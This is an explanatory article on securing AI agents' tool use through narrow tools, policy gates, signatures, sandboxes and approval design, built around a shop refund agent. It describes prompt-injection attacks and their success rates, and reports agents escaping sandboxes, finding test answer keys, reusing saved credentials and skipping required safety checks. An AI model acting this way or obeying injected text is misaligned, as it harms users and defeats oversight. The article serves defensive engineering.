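# Securing AI agents' tool use with restricted interfaces, cryptographic checks and isolated execution

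## How an agent uses tools and where a call can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model requests an action, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model makes its next request. The agent acts through tools, which are programs it can ask to run, files it can edit and services it can call. When a chatbot goes wrong, it usually just gives a bad answer, but an agent can pay out money, delete records or send private files to a stranger. Engineers therefore put a good deal of work into limiting what an agent can do through its tools, whatever the model requests.

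Most methods for securing agents' tool use are older than agents. Operating systems have long confined programs to sandboxes, which limit the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Banks and web services use cryptography to check who sent a request and whether anyone altered it on the way. The agent is the new component. A conventional program follows steps that one person wrote and another could review, but an agent picks its steps as it goes. It picks them from instructions in ordinary language, some of which come from people the operator has no reason to trust.

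### The path of one call

A customer-service agent for an online shop might have one tool that reads orders, one that issues refunds and one that runs Python code. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) demonstrates a similar agent, which writes a short script to calculate a restocking deduction and then records the refund in the shop's database. Suppose a customer writes that a $149 order arrived damaged and asks for a refund.

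1. The message goes to the harness, the software around the model. The harness combines it with the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each tool, and passes the whole to the model. Software can already refuse at this point, by screening the message before it reaches the model.
2. The model answers with a tool call: a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments, here the refund tool, an order number and $149. No money has moved. The model has produced some text, and other software has to act on it.
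3. The harness reads the call. It can refuse a tool that is missing from the agent's list, an argument of the wrong type or an amount that breaks a fixed rule (code that applies such rules is a policy gate). It can also hold the call until a person approves it.
4. The harness sends the call to a server that offers the refund tool. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools. A proxy on the network between harness and server can refuse the call on its way.
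5. The MCP server checks the caller's access token, a credential, usually short-lived, that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. Without a suitable token the server refuses.
6. The server passes the request to the target service, in this case the shop's order database. The database has permissions and rules of its own, and can refuse a refund larger than the price on record.
7. The result travels back. The harness can inspect it, and withhold it, before it enters the model's input and the loop starts again.

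The code tool needs one more check, because a single call can start a program that attempts thousands of operations. A sandbox can refuse each one when the program tries to open a file or a network connection.

The software at each of these points has different information, and no single point has everything a good check would need. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that hosts the agent enforces security policy and consent, handles the user's authorisation decisions and keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only the context it needs. This helps privacy but limits what a server can check. The refund server receives an order number and an amount but not the conversation that led to them, so it cannot tell whether the customer asked for the refund or something else prompted it. The harness has the conversation but not the price on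 record or the history of earlier refunds, unless it looks them up.

The protocol leaves much of this to whoever builds the application. Its specification describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model may find and invoke them automatically (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but does not prescribe how an application should arrange that. A change in the July 2026 version helps proxies. The sample call in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* includes the tool's name both in the body of the web request and in the header lines that precede it. Arcade, a vendor of agent tooling, notes that intermediaries can therefore route a call without opening the body. A proxy could block the refund tool using the header alone, but to apply a rule about the size of a refund, it would have to read the amount in the body.

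### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's May 2026 engineering account, *How we contain Claude across products*, divides the risks by whether they start with the user, the model or an outsider.

User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. A support worker might ask the agent to skip an annoying check, or might approve a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. The engineers write that better models misread situations less often but are also better at finding ways around a restriction, including ways that nobody thought to forbid. Outside attackers may use conventional hacking against the harness or a proxy, or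 attack the model through the text it reads.

These categories can overlap in practice. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic playing the attacker emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was an outsider, but the instructions came from a legitimate user and the model followed them, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack. The shop's agent faces a similar problem every day because its users are members of the public, and any of them may be the attacker.

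### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that reaches the model and steers it into actions its user or operator did not intend. Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report on the model's testing that it published on 1 September 2026. An attacker sends an email with hidden text that asks for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

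The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. A database keeps commands separate from the records they act on, but a language model receives one long sequence of text. Developers mark which parts come from the operator, the user or a tool, but the model has only learned to follow those marks and does not always do so. Vetting the tool does not prevent the attack either, because a legitimate connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a project description that an attacker has written. In the shop, the hostile text could be in a delivery note that the order-reading tool returns as written.

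In its May 2026 account, Anthropic reported that such attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker revises the text in light of earlier failures. These rates come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark of the security firm Gray Swan. The rate after 100 attempts matters more for an agent that anyone can write to. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, so repeated attempts alone could produce a rise of the size Anthropic reported.

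Newer models score better on collections of known attacks. On a different Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks chosen because they transferred well between models, Anthropic reported attack success rates against Fable 5.1 of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. The rate for the best model from another company was 9.2% after 15 attempts. The Opus 4.7 figures come from different attacks and a different number of attempts, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend. Most of the remaining successes came in tasks where the agent operates a graphical interface. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported the same weakness in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it covered.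 The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios for Opus 5 as a browser agent. The same article noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, and its September system card contains an example. Gray Swan ran two versions of an automated attacker against the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It had trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended reasoning, with and without probes. Probes inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

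| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The test conditions were harsh because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked, which real attackers can rarely do. The Fable 5.1 row also needs careful reading, because safety classifiers diverted many of its requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded only on requests that went to Opus 4.8, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. By contrast, some of the successful attacks on Opus 5 were against the model directly. Its attack success rate rose from under 3% to over 90% on unchanged tasks, which makes it hard to treat any single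 low figure as a property of the model alone.

### Limits outside the model

The shop could add a line to the system prompt telling the model never to refund more than the order total. Saboo and Dong call such lines soft constraints. Injected text can override them because they are just part of the text that shapes the model's output, and their effect may shift when somebody edits the prompt or updates the model. An instruction may also be wrong. In the incidents behind Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude was told in its test instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

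A classifier, a second model that flags suspicious text or risky calls, is a separate and often useful safeguard, but it makes errors. According to Anthropic's May 2026 figures, the classifier that approves or blocks commands in its coding agent, Claude Code, let through about 17% of overeager actions.

A rule in the refund service compares the requested amount with the price on record and refuses if the request is larger. The wording of the customer's message is not an input to that comparison, so an excessive request for $10,000 fails however it is phrased and however often it is repeated. The rule also applies whether the request results from an attacker's trick, a model's arithmetic error or a dishonest employee. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to secrets: if credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside it can leak them. The company's engineers therefore advise containing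 the agent's environment first and steering the model's behaviour second.

Such limits sometimes fail. A cap on refunds doesn't stop a false claim for $149, and the code that enforces the cap can have bugs. In Anthropic's products, the mature isolation software held up, and the weaknesses were in the parts the company had built around it. But engineers can find and fix such bugs, then write tests that catch them if they return. Training can only make a model less likely to follow a persuasive instruction, without ruling it out.

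### Proving who sent a request

Some facts about a call, such as who made it and whether it has changed since its sender approved it, are not visible in the call itself. Cryptographic checks, built from a few basic components, can verify them.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a refund from $149.00 to $10,000.00 gives a different one. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that share a hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who alters a refund record can also replace the hash stored beside it.

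A message authentication code closes that gap with a secret key. The sender computes the code from the message and the key, and the checker, who holds the same key, recomputes it and compares the two. An intruder without the key cannot produce a matching code. Because the sender and the checker can both produce one, the code cannot settle a dispute between them about who wrote the message.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and hands out the public one, which lets anyone check a signature but not create one. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that the message has not changed since. The signer usually signs a hash of the message, so both sides must first write the data in exactly the same form. Saboo and Dong's code sorts the fields of each refund because a different order would give a different hash.

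None of these stops a replay. If someone copies a signed refund request and sends it again, the signature is still valid. The usual remedy is a nonce, a value that the sender uses only once and includes in the signed message. The checker records each nonce and refuses any message that repeats one. If the signed message also includes an expiry time, the checker rejects the message after that time, which limits how long a stolen request is useful and lets the checker discard old nonces.

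### Google's three layers

Saboo and Dong, who work at Google, combine these measures for their refund agent. They assume that an attacker can mislead the model, so they put the guarantees outside the model.

The first layer is signed writes. Each agent has its own private key in a hardware module that the key never leaves, and the database verifies a signature before it accepts any change. A separate scan keeps checking the stored rows. The second layer isolates scripts that the agent writes by running them under gVisor, software that stands between a program and the machine's operating-system kernel. Each script has no network connection, 64 megabytes of memory and five seconds to finish. The third layer combines a gateway, which applies fixed rules to incoming prompts and outgoing calls, with automated tests that developers rerun whenever the prompt or model changes.

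In the paper's example, an attacker demands $10,000 for the $149 order and asks the agent to run a script that prints the host's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. The gateway screens the message for known attack phrases. If the model complies anyway, the gateway checks the database command against the order limit. The script has no network access, so it can't send anything out, and the gateway searches outgoing text for card numbers and certain key formats. If an intruder bypasses the agent and edits the amount in the database, the signature no longer matches and the scan raises an alarm.

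Saboo and Dong offer this as a pattern with runnable code and report no measured attack rates. Their local version replaces the hardware-backed signature with a message authentication code so that developers can try it without a cloud account. The database guard then holds the same key as the agent and could forge the agent's writes, so the local version lacks the full design's proof of authorship.

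The layers cannot replace one another. An agent under an attacker's influence will sign a bad refund with its genuine key, and the signature will verify, so the gateway has to check the amount. The quality of the gateway's rules matters more than the fact that they are fixed. A list of attack phrases gives the same answer every time, but that answer depends on wording that the attacker chooses. Comparing the requested amount with the price on record avoids this problem. The demonstration only approximates that comparison, by searching the database command for the figure 149.00.

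## Deciding what the agent may reach and who approves exceptions

A rule that checks a refund against the price on record is useful only once somebody has decided that the agent should issue refunds at all. That decision starts with listing the files and services the job needs, the credentials those services require, and the actions that nobody can undo.

The shop's lists are short. The agent needs the text of the refund policy and a scratch folder for its scripts. It calls the order database with a token that lets it read orders and record refunds. Two of its possible actions cannot be undone: paying a customer and showing one customer's details to another.

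The next step is to work out the worst outcome if the agent misused everything on the lists at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells operators to consider an agent that misunderstands its task, exceeds its scope or is manipulated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The cause barely affects the size of the loss, which depends mostly on the credentials. Suppose 5,000 orders averaging $80 are still within the refund period. A token that can refund any of them puts $400,000 at risk, while one limited to the order under discussion risks $149. The shop can choose between those tokens without estimating how likely an attack is.

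Six security agencies from five countries give a larger example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). For convenience, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies advise operators to grant the least access a task requires and to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies would also confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent meets that condition only if other limits keep the losses it could cause small.

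### Three arrangements at Anthropic

Anthropic sells three agent products and contains each one differently. Its engineers chose the arrangement largely by asking what the typical user could judge.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The user has no commands to approve, because the code cannot reach the user's computer. Anthropic's own infrastructure and other customers' sessions remain exposed, so most of the work before launch went into conventional network and server security. The agent is also somewhat less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot open the user's local files. The container confines only code, but claude.ai can also call connectors to outside services. A connector with permission to send email can send it however strict the container is.

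Claude Code works on a developer's machine, where it needs files, a command line and often the network. Anthropic assumed that its users could read a shell command and would know, for instance, that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and its contents. At launch, the agent could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic later added an operating-system sandbox, in which the agent can change files in the project folder without asking but has no network access by default. The developer decides on requests for access beyond these limits.

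This leaves the project folder exposed, along with any secrets in files elsewhere that the agent can still read. A process outside the sandbox also decides whether to sandbox each command, so one careless approval can let a command run without the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the developer had agreed to trust a project. Its engineers now hold back a project's settings until the developer has answered the trust question.

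Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to understand shell commands, so asking them to approve one would add little protection. Cowork's original design therefore runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen, and login credentials stay outside the virtual machine. An office worker can judge which folders to share and whether to allow reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deletion. The agent can't damage files in a read-only folder, but if only deletion is forbidden, it can still overwrite a document with something useless.

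The agent can also act through any connector the user adds, and the virtual machine hides its activity from the security software that many employers run on their computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring. Anthropic is also phasing out this local arrangement, keeping it for existing desktop deployments and, on its Pro and Max plans, only for tasks that began before 6 October 2026. Cowork still asks for approval before permanently deleting any file, according to Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely*, and users can judge that kind of request.

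### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code's early design relied on developers reading each approval prompt. Within weeks of launch, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. Its usage data showed that users accepted about 93% of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a figure of 97%.

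Both percentages come from counting clicks in the live product. They don't measure how many harmful actions got through, because most requests were probably routine and a careful reviewer would have accepted those too. An experiment in the August article gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

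Anthropic published the result as part of its case for replacing manual approval. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and developers may take more care with a real database. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were the same after 50 prompts as at the start.

Poorly designed prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, it attributed the problem to automatic approval, which some users had switched on to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it is approving whatever the script contains.

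Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans appear less often and are easier to read, but users may also reject a plan because it is poorly designed rather than dangerous.

Many users write standing permissions to reduce approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node script, which allows almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that learns from repeated approvals could permanently allow actions that users approved because they were tired or rushed.

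A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts by making more actions safe to allow without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports an 84% reduction in the company's internal usage, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. An operator could get the same reduction from a sandbox that restricts almost nothing, so fewer prompts are an improvement only if the operator would let the agent act unsupervised within the sandbox's limits.

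### Letting software approve

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. They found that in the commercial agents, the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users might have little or no control over. Claude Code's version is auto mode, now the starting mode for interactive sessions.

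In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges most other actions in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, and the second reasons more slowly about whatever the first flagged. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier, and withholds tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to a person.

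The widely cited figures for this system come from three sets of data of very different sizes.

| Data | Number of actions | Error, quick check only | Error, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real overeager actions by Claude | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

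The claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions is based on the 52 real cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes actions that nobody noticed. The 0.4% figure comes from a much larger sample, but it describes only the work of one company's staff.

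The slower stage spares users most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions, which may suit a programmer editing code better than a shop paying out money. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

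Auto mode did far better than the human testers in the August experiment, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so the two together would still have missed 110. The test commands were clearly dangerous, however, and much of the difficulty in ordinary work is deciding whether a reasonable-looking action is one the user wanted.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder judgement independently. The researchers gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, along with a set of prompt-injection cases. On the maintenance tasks, the automatic approvers let through 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked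 between 10% and 37% of in-scope actions. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's approver, the number it missed varied between 10 and 16.

The cause was mostly missing information. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result. For example, one user asked for old files to be deleted but did not say that colleagues' files should be kept. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request naming the permitted environment, owner and component (or, for branch clean-ups, the protected branches). On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrongful blocks also fell. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Switching to a stronger approving model did not consistently improve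 results.

The benchmark leaves scope unclear on purpose, so 54% to 93% is not an everyday error rate. The added sentences also came from the answer key, whereas a real user's description would have gaps. Even so, the result supports a second use for the lists made at the start of this process. Besides using them to decide which credentials to issue, an operator can give them to an automatic approver, which would otherwise have to infer the limits.

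An approver can also doubt that an action is authorised and still allow it. In one run with explicit limits, Codex's approver rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effects small or reversible. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a deny rule in Claude Code applies in every mode, including the one that skips approvals. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

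### Microsoft's case for control in the runtime

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in live cloud systems, where a mistaken command can take a service offline. After running it for a year, two of its engineers, Mehta and Agarwal (2026), argued in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that neither standing credentials nor step-by-step approval works well. Standing credentials, which remain available whether or not a task needs them, let the agent work alone, but any error could then cause an outage or leak. Requiring approval for every meaningful step removes most of the agent's benefit, because a person ends up "operating the system one click at a time".

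Their evidence comes from incidents that involved no attacker. In an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, then asked a researcher, the human in the loop, to complete the step it could not perform. The researcher did so, and the agent saved the new credentials for later use. In another case, the agent needed to read a screenshot and sent it to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The agent also found a customer's secret during an investigation and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.

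In the fourth incident, the agent had permission to take the action it took. Its instructions required it to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent remembered a similar case that had turned out well and shut the machine down anyway. Better credential protection would not have helped, because the agent made the wrong decision while using a valid credential.

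Mehta and Agarwal concluded that control should move into the runtime, the software and infrastructure that carry out the agent's actions, at points the agent cannot alter. Their team now runs the agent's code in a virtual machine separate from the software that sets policy and issues credentials. A proxy outside that machine adds a single-use credential to an approved request. The requester's role determines which tools the agent has, so a junior employee can't use an administrator's powers through the agent.

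This design keeps human review. At the time of the article, the agent could read without approval, every change needed a person's approval, and the system blocked deletions outright. The engineers considered this safe but crude, because restarting a spare test machine needed the same approval as restarting one that thousands of customers depend on. They were building a separate guard that weighs the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Low-risk actions with current evidence would go ahead without approval. A person would still decide when the target is critical, when the evidence is missing or out of date, or when the action is irreversible and has serious consequences. Under that test, the shutdown would have gone to a person because the logging service had failed.

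The article gives no error rates for the guard, which its designers describe as the least settled part of the system. Customers can already give an agent more autonomy than the article's approval policy allows. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* offers a read-only mode, a mode in which a person approves each proposal, and an autonomous mode. Microsoft recommends starting with approvals and switching to autonomous mode once the customer trusts the agent to handle a given kind of fault.

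### Sorting the refund agent's actions

The shop can apply the same reasoning to its own agent. The agent can take an action without approval if misusing it would do almost no harm. If the database holds the facts needed to judge an action, a fixed rule can check it faster and more consistently than a person. People should review the cases that call for judgement, provided there are few enough to read properly. The agent should not have access to actions its job never requires, so nobody has to judge them.

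The approver must be an employee, because the customer may be the attacker. The employee should see the order, the amount, the customer's earlier refunds and the reason for the claim, rather than a database command. The dollar limits below are examples. A real shop would base them on its own losses and how many cases its staff can review carefully.

| Treatment | Action | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
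| Free | Read the refund policy | The policy is public and the agent cannot edit it |
| Free | Calculate a deduction in the sandbox | The script has no network access, and its answer moves no money |
| Rule-checked | Read an order | The order belongs to the customer who has logged in |
| Rule-checked | Refund up to $200, including the $149 order | All refunds on the order stay within the price paid, and the day's total stays under $2,000 |
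| Human-approved | Refund more than $200, up to the price paid | A mistake would cost more, and such claims are rare enough to read |
| Human-approved | Refund a customer's third damage claim in a year | The amount may be valid while the claim is false |
| Human-approved | Refund when a record is missing or a check has failed | The rule lacks the facts it needs |
| Unavailable | Refund more than the price paid | The job never requires it, so the $10,000 demand fails without review |
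| Unavailable | Read other customers' orders, or delete any order | One request could expose or destroy thousands of records |
| Unavailable | Change its own limits or delete its logs | Either would weaken every other row |

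## Narrowing the tools and checking every call

The shop now has a table of what its agent may do, and software has to enforce it. Developers can build tools that can't perform most harmful actions, and put a policy gate between the model and those tools to check the calls that are still possible.

### Making each tool do less

The quickest way to let an agent issue refunds is to give it a general tool, such as a command line or a function that runs any database query. But calls to such a tool are hard to check. A database query is a small program, and a gate would have to analyze what it does to tell a refund from a deletion. Saboo and Dong's search for the figure 149.00 shows how rough such a check can be.

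A narrow tool avoids the problem. The shop can replace the query function with `issue_refund`, which takes an order number, an amount and a reason. The database query stays inside the function's code, so the model supplies those three values and can't request anything else through this tool.

The developer then limits what can go in each blank. The order number must match the shop's format, the amount must be a positive whole number of cents, and the reason must come from a short list such as "damaged" or "wrong item". The amount must be positive because carelessly written code could turn a refund of minus $50 into a charge. The fixed list of reasons keeps out free text, which could carry hostile instructions to whatever reads the record next.

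Reading and writing belong in separate tools. `look_up_order` can then connect through a read-only database account, so even a bug in the tool can't alter a record.

Some values should not come from the model. `issue_refund` needs no customer number, because the server gets it from the login, and no destination, because the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. If injected text tells the agent to send the refund to another account, the tool has no parameter for that account's number. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's identity the same way. In its design, the platform attaches the identity to each call, outside the arguments, because an agent that could state its own identity could pick one with looser rules.

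Developers can also narrow results. The proxy that Millstone and colleagues built can add a filter to a query, cap the number of records returned, and remove fields before the reply enters the model's input. This requires a description of the reply's structure, which most tools don't declare. In a 2026 count that Millstone and colleagues cite, 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers did.

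Narrow tools take time to write, and each covers only a task that somebody foresaw. That is acceptable for a refund agent, which needs only a handful of functions. A coding agent usually needs a shell, because nobody can predict every command a programming task might require. More of its limits therefore have to come from the sandbox.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

The harness fetches a list of available tools from the MCP server before the model can call any of them. A proxy can remove forbidden tools from that list, so they never reach the model. It can also refuse forbidden calls. These protections are separate, so a server that only hides a tool will still run it for anyone who calls it by name.

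Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built an MCP proxy that restricts both which tools an agent sees and which it can call. Each tool has labels such as "payments" or "analytics", each agent presents a token that contains its role, and a policy file sets which labels each role may use. The proxy lists only the tools with a permitted label. It checks the label again when an agent calls a tool, because a model can invent a tool's name or copy one from injected text.

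Uppala also tested whether telling the model the rules would be enough. The test used 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, and 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool was a forbidden one. A quarter of the tasks named the forbidden operation and a quarter implied it. The rest either included a claim of special authority or began with a harmless request that led up to the operation. Each model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

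| Model | All tools listed, no rules given | All tools listed, permitted tools named in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked especially well on Haiku. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer asked an analytics agent for an urgent $5,000 refund, and Haiku chose the refund tool. It chose a forbidden tool in 96% of such tasks when it had no rules and in 22% when the prompt named the permitted tools.

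The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't pick a tool that is missing from its list. The middle column is the main finding, but it probably overstates everyday failure because Uppala required the models to call some tool on every task. A second test let them decline, and it included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the rules in the prompt, Haiku made no call on 99 of these requests, Qwen on 35 and Llama on 13. When the proxy hid the forbidden tools, Qwen's count rose to 86 and Llama's to 29, so Llama still usually called a tool that could not do the job. All three models are also small, and two date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current models. An operator who swaps models often might still prefer a limit that doesn't depend on them.

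The proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the tool list. Uppala treats three kinds of attack as out of scope: theft of the key that signs the role tokens, tampering with the tool registry (for example, by planting a malicious tool description), and delegation to a second agent with broader permissions than the first.

A more important limit for the shop is that the proxy allows or blocks calls by label without checking the amount, so an agent that may use the refund tool can refund any sum. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a related weakness on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. In banking, the attacker and the customer often want to use the same tool, and only the arguments differ. A filter that selected the tools for each task cut attack success from 46.5% to 11.8%, but it also removed tools that legitimate work needed,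 and success on tasks without an attack fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. A gate that examined each call stopped every attack by the benchmark's measure, with 70.8% success on tasks without an attack.

### One refund through the gate

Suppose a customer paid $80 for a lamp that arrived scratched, and the agent requests a $60 refund. The gate processes the call in six steps.

1. It identifies the agent from its access token and the customer from the login session. If either is missing, it refuses.
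2. It looks for `issue_refund` on the list of tools this agent may use. A tool that isn't on the list fails here, whether or not anyone thought to forbid it.
3. It checks the form of the arguments. The order number is well formed, the amount is 6,000 cents and the reason is "damaged".
4. It fetches the facts from the shop's own records. The order belongs to this customer, who paid $80, has had nothing back on it and has made no other damage claim this year. The agent has refunded $1,450 so far today.
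5. It applies the rules. The $60 is within the $80 paid and below the $200 limit for refunds without approval, and it brings the day's total to $1,510, under the cap of $2,000. The possible answers are to allow the call, refuse it or hold it for an employee, and here the gate allows it.
6. It records the decision and passes the call to the refund service.

If the agent requests a $600 refund for the same lamp, the call passes the first three steps because the amount is well-formed. It fails at step 5 because $600 is more than the customer paid. The shop's table also sends refunds above $200 to an employee, so two rules apply. When rules conflict, the gate should apply the stricter one, so it refuses this call without sending it to an employee.

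The gate could instead reduce the $600 to $80 and continue the call. Millstone and colleagues allow this kind of adjustment only where the tool's description declares which direction of change is safe. For refunds, refusal is better, because a request for more than seven times the price suggests that something has gone wrong, and quietly paying $80 would hide the problem.

If the agent requests the same $60 refund again, the request fails because only $20 of the price is left to refund. But if the two requests arrive at the same moment, both checks may run before either refund is recorded, and the shop could pay $120. Millstone and colleagues therefore require decisions that depend on the same history to be made one at a time. In the shop, the database should check the balance and record the refund as a single operation.

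The wording of a rule also matters when a fact is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish rules that forbid a call while a condition holds from rules that require a condition before the call. If the price record fails to load, a rule that forbids refunds above the price lets the call through because there is no price to exceed, whereas a rule that requires a recorded price at least as large as the refund blocks it. Their gate also accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims, so injected text can't get a payment through by stating that the user has approved it. The shop has to be stricter and treat a customer's message only as evidence of what the customer asked for.

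Designers disagree about what an agent should be told after a refusal. The gate in *NOMOS* returns the rule and the policy sentence behind it, so the agent can try something permitted. Millstone and colleagues return only a failure, which reveals less to an attacker about the limits. A customer already knows what the lamp cost, so the shop loses little by explaining why it refused $600, but it might want to keep its threshold for fraud review secret.

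### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The second $60 request failed because of something the agent had done earlier. Traditional access controls mostly judge each action alone, which is not enough for agents. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) points out that a call that is safe alone may be harmful after another, such as one that reads an untrusted source.

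In one *NOMOS* test, a user only asked a question, but injected text led the agent to make four payments of $10,000. The compiled rules permitted the payments because each went to somebody the account had paid before. A daily cap would have limited the loss whatever the reason for the payments.

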